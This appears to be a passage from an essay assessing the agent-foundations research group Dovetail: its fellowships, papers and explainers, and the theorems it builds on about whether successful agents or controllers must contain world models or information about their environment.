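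The assumptions would also have to fit real training, and a company would need a reason to act on the result. Companies probably wouldn't build a safe architecture that performed much worse than its rivals. Dovetail hopes to reduce this "alignment tax", what developers give up to make a system safe, by finding designs that are both useful and harmless.

Even a much smaller result would help a funder. Someone could train a few hundred simple policies in varied environments and check whether the short, successful ones contain world models more often than the rest. This could show early on that a definition was wrong, though it wouldn't prove anything about superintelligence.

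Readers of *My research agenda in agent foundations* disagreed about how much of this to ask for. One wanted feedback more often than every few years, and another feared that pressure for quick, legible results would push researchers towards easier questions. Altair wrote there that he hoped to have a substantial body of results after six years, even if they were negative. Counting from early 2022, that period ends in December 2027.

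## What has Dovetail produced?

Dovetail's first fellowship led to eight posts and no papers. A year later the group had two papers, both about how much an agent must know about its world to succeed in it. Both go further than the small results of the first fellowship, but neither solves the agent structure problem.

### The first fellowship

The programme for the four fellows' closing event, *Dovetail’s agent foundations fellowship talks & discussion*, lists Harwood, José Pedro Faustino, Dalcy Ku and Daniel C as speakers alongside Altair. Ku was an undergraduate at Harvard, and Daniel C was a master's student in applied mathematics at Imperial College London. In about 1,000 paid hours, the four fellows wrote four explainers of existing research, two posts with small original results and two opinion pieces. That is about 125 hours per post, though they spent much of that time learning the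 field.

Altair encouraged explainers because he thinks most research is badly explained, and because writing one shows people the gaps in their own understanding. For example, *An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”* explains a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt about agents that cope with changes in their surroundings. Daniel C published his progress as dialogues in *Towards building blocks of ontologies* because he found that conversations revealed what other people didn't follow.

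In *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, Altair said the fellowship lacked papers because there were no results yet to publish. The other three-month programmes he had seen produce papers mostly ran experiments on small models, which can be written up even when the outcome is surprising. Others had a leader, such as a professor with a laboratory, who already had small projects to hand out. He also blamed his own lack of skill, and said the explainers might have taken time away from new results. He thought somebody else might have turned the fellows' material into papers, but that those papers would mostly have wasted readers' time.

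His view of his own ability was just as mixed. He was teaching himself graduate mathematics and felt it was going well, he could hold his own in technical conversations, and almost all his anonymous feedback was positive. But he still had no result of his own, and he moved slightly towards "maybe just do the leading instead of the object-level research". He also regretted giving the fellows four unrelated projects, since some would have been equally happy to work together.

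### What must a controller know?

Much of Dovetail's early work was about old theorems in control theory, some of which are overrated. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem, usually summarised as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". The theorem shows that the simplest of the best regulators always responds to the same state of the system in the same way. Harwood agreed with a reader that it "has nothing to do with modelling and is not very interesting". *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, one of the first cohort's original results, extends the theorem to a regulator with imperfect knowledge of its environment.

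The internal model principle is closer to what Dovetail wants. It applies to a controller that keeps a system exactly on target while the system's surroundings keep changing. With no error to react to, the controller has to generate the right corrections itself, so some part of it must change in step with the surroundings. If the surroundings cycle through three states that each need a different correction, the controller must also go through at least three states.

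This depends on several assumptions. One is detectability, which means roughly that two states of the environment count as the same state if the controller never responds differently to them. According to Harwood, the control theorist Murray Wonham and his colleagues think such assumptions hold naturally whenever a controller is doing its job. Harwood saw "a bunch of issues" with that, and wrote a separate post on seven ways to improve the principle.

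### The Touchette-Lloyd theorem

Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved a more useful theorem in a 2004 paper, which Harwood helped to explain in *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*. It concerns entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and a coin that always lands heads has none. A controller looks at the state of its target, acts once, and tries to make the final state as predictable as possible. Then

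Δ*H* ≤ *B* + *I*.

Δ*H* is the reduction in entropy from the initial state to the final one. *B* is the largest reduction possible for a blind controller, one whose action doesn't depend on the state. *I* is the mutual information between the state and the action, the number of bits by which learning the action reduces uncertainty about the state. If a controller reduces entropy by two bits more than any blind controller could, its actions must carry at least two bits of information about the state.

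The simplest example is a single random bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, that the controller can either keep or flip. Flipping a bit without measuring it never makes it more predictable, so a blind controller can't reduce its entropy, and *B* is zero. A controller with a perfect sensor flips every 1 and keeps every 0, so the result is always 0. It has removed one bit of entropy using one bit of information. If the sensor is wrong 10% of the time, the result is 1 in a tenth of cases, which leaves about 0.47 bits of entropy. The controller has then removed about 0.53 bits, which equals the information its sensor provides.

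The proof is short. On the occasions when a controller chooses to flip, it acts just like a blind controller that always flips, so it can't reduce entropy by more than *B*. The same is true for every other action. The only further advantage comes from sorting the initial states by action, which is worth *I* bits. *B* has to be the blind maximum over all possible initial distributions because the sorted groups can have very different distributions from the original one. The sequel, *Proof Explained*, says the authors took a long time to appreciate this.

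It also makes the guarantee weak in some cases. The sequel describes a game in which a computer picks a random string of five bits and the player names a string. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise it outputs its original string. A player who sees the first four bits and always guesses 1 for the last is right half the time, and reduces the entropy from 5 bits to 2.83. The blind maximum for this game is one bit, so the theorem guarantees that the player has at least 1.17 bits of information, although the player actually has 4. Testing the same player only on strings that end in 1 raises the guarantee to 3 bits. An outside observer trying to measure how much an AI system knows would therefore have to choose the tests carefully.

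Information isn't enough for success either. A player could see all five bits and still achieve nothing by always naming the exact opposite string. A controller can also know its target's current state without knowing how the target works. *Proof Explained* ends with several open problems, including how to extend the theorem from entropy to expected utility and how to tell whether a controller models its environment's dynamics as well as its state.

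### Do general agents need world models?

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) deals with the dynamics directly. Dovetail invited its 2025 applicants to improve the paper's theorem. The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, where each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability. The agent sees the full state and can pursue many different goals, each a sequence of up to *n* steps. For every goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent, where δ is its failure rate.

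Richens and colleagues proved that anyone with access to such an agent can estimate every transition probability *P* in its environment, using only its choices. The error is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

The method gives the agent a choice between two goals. For example, a robot can try to open a stiff door a hundred times, aiming for either at least 30 successes or fewer than 30, and it has to signal its choice with its first action. A competent robot picks whichever is more likely. By changing the threshold and watching where the robot switches, an observer can estimate how often the door opens. The error is at most about 7.5 percentage points if the true probability is one half, the agent's failure rate is 10%, and it can handle goals of 101 steps. Goals about four times as long would halve that bound.

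The probabilities of rare events are much harder to recover. For a transition with a probability of one in a thousand, the estimate from the same agent could be off by almost five in a thousand. An agent can perform well without modeling such events, so a developer who extracted its world model to check for unlikely disasters might not find them. Richens and colleagues also proved that even the best agent that optimizes only for the immediate result of its next action gives no useful limits on the transition probabilities.

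The original proof assumed that the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation and can see the whole state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. This brings the theorem closer to real systems, since a chatbot usually picks its words partly at random and a robot's camera can't see behind a wall. Santiago Cifuentes joined Dovetail in November 2025 and presented the work at the end of January, and the paper is dated 4 February. Altair had thought three months too short for this kind of research. Removing two obvious assumptions from an existing theorem was probably a much better project for a short fellowship than the agent structure problem itself.

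### How much must a single-minded agent know?

In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) changed a different part of the theorem. They found the goals used by Richens and colleagues unnatural and wanted to require less of the agent. Their agent only has to maximize one reward, which depends on the state of the environment. It can maximize the total over a fixed period, a total that gives less weight to later rewards, or the long-run average.

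The explainer, *How much information does an optimal policy contain about its environment?*, begins with a mouse that always chews through yellow boxes and ignores blue ones. Anyone who knows that the mouse always finds the cheese can work out which boxes contain it. Harwood and colleagues calculated how much an observer learns in general. Suppose the observer starts with no idea how the environment works, so every possible set of transition probabilities is equally likely. Learning which policy is optimal then provides exactly

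*n* log₂ *m* bits,

where *n* is now the number of states and *m* is the number of actions. With three states and two actions, that is 3 bits. The answer is the same for any reward, as long as at least two states have different rewards.

The proof divides the possible environments according to which policy is best in each. There are *m*ⁿ policies, because the agent can choose any of *m* actions in each of *n* states. Harwood and colleagues first showed that ties are too rare to affect the calculation. They then showed that every policy is best in an equal share of environments. If policy A is best in an environment, policy B becomes best when the effects of the actions they choose are swapped in every state where they differ, and this swap doesn't change the volume of environments. The observer therefore learns which of *m*ⁿ equal shares the real environment belongs to, which is *n* log₂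 *m* bits of information.

This is a neat result, but the amount of information is small. An environment with ten states and four actions takes 360 separate numbers to describe, and the best policy provides 20 bits, about one bit for every eighteen numbers. Twenty bits is also exactly what it takes to write the policy as a lookup table with one action for each state, so the theorem doesn't distinguish such a table from an agent. Harwood and colleagues acknowledge that their result concerns only the amount of information, not its form, and according to the explainer, this is still "a long way" from showing that the agent has a world model.

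The theorem may be more useful as a limit on what people can learn from behavior. Whatever the observer believes beforehand, learning which of *m*ⁿ policies is best provides at most *n* log₂ *m* bits on average. In this setting, someone who watches an agent pursue one goal can't recover the detailed model that Richens and colleagues could extract from a more general agent.

The agent also has to be perfectly optimal, have no memory, see the whole state and never act at random. Harwood and colleagues want to relax all of these assumptions. Perfect optimality is probably the most important one to relax, since no trained AI system is perfectly optimal, and Altair's formal version of the agent structure problem requires a result for policies that come within some margin of optimal. They ask whether such a result exists but don't have one yet.

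### Natural latents

Harwood has also worked with the researcher Jeremy Gillen on natural latents, the subject of another problem that Dovetail offered to applicants. A natural latent is a summary of what two sets of observations have in common. In Harwood's example, someone picks one of 32 coins with different biases and tosses it 200 times, then another 200. The coin's bias is approximately a natural latent because people can estimate it about equally well from either set of tosses and, once they know it, the first set doesn't help them predict the second.

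The exact bias is hard to recover from the tosses, but it is usually easy to tell whether the bias is above or below one half. Harwood and Gillen want to prove that, in general, whenever an approximate natural latent exists, there is another, almost as good, that people can determine from either set of observations with little uncertainty.

They had not proved it when Harwood posted an update, but they had found two simple candidates. The first copies one set of observations, which works well if the two sets are closely related. The second ignores both sets, which works well if they are nearly independent. In Gillen's numerical tests on one family of distributions, the best latent of the more certain kind never seemed to have more than twice the error of the best latent overall, and other families gave similar results.

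The larger hope behind this research is that different minds will settle on the same natural summaries of the world, so that people can find familiar concepts inside an AI. Dovetail's authors disagree about this. One essay listed in Dovetail's *Our Writings* argues that minds share concepts almost entirely because the minds are similar, not because of anything about the world. Adragna, a fellow in the winter of 2025–26, later pointed out that a dataset can contain a massive number of natural latents. A collection of dogs has one for "dog", but any subset of those dogs might have its own, and twenty dogs have more than a million subsets. A theory of natural latents would also have to predict which of them an AI learns.

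### The ARIA-funded cohorts

The winter fellows' projects had more in common than those of the first cohort. *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks & discussion* lists talks by Cifuentes and Margot Stakenborg on world models, and one by Léo Cymbalista on computational mechanics, which Cymbalista hoped to use to decide when one process is modelling another. Guillermo Martin spoke about when rewards can represent an agent's preferences. Winter Cross's talk, "Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured", seems from its title the closest to the agent structure problem. Cifuentes, Martin and Cross also commented on a draft of the paper by Harwood and colleagues.

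One fellow in the 2026 cohort found a gap in the Touchette-Lloyd theorem. Suppose an agent has to go out dressed for the weather. An agent that always stays at home has a perfectly predictable outcome without looking outside, so the blind maximum is high, and the theorem doesn't imply that an agent that dresses correctly 99% of the time has any information about the weather. The fellow proved a similar theorem based on how close the agent gets to a chosen goal instead of how predictable the outcome is. The new theorem implies that this agent must have information about the weather.

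The fellow had significant help with the proofs from two OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Altair had found it too expensive to pay people to write proofs in Lean, but AI now does this at scale. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an AI model, and about 45% came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's "...and the proof is checked in Lean" (November 2026). Cheaper proofs should help a group like Dovetail, though they won't show whether it has chosen the right definitions.

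### Has anyone else used the work?

Most signs of Dovetail's influence come from people connected to it. For example, Harwood and colleagues cite Cifuentes's paper, but this mainly shows that the group now builds on its own work. People have also read the explainers closely enough to find problems in them. When one reader questioned a step in Harwood's post on the internal model principle, Harwood agreed that he had been "sloppy" and added a correction.

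Goyal and Yadav's *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* also extends the theorem by Richens and colleagues to agents that can't see their whole environment, provided that an observer can restart the environment and test the agent repeatedly. Their abstract doesn't mention any connection to Dovetail. The overlap suggests that Cifuentes chose a problem other people thought worth solving, but also that somebody might have made similar progress without Dovetail's funding.

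The fellowship's effect on its members is easier to see. Two of the first four fellows, Harwood and Faustino, became equal first authors of the group's paper with Altair. Altair's guess that he might do more good by leading research than by doing it himself looks reasonable so far.
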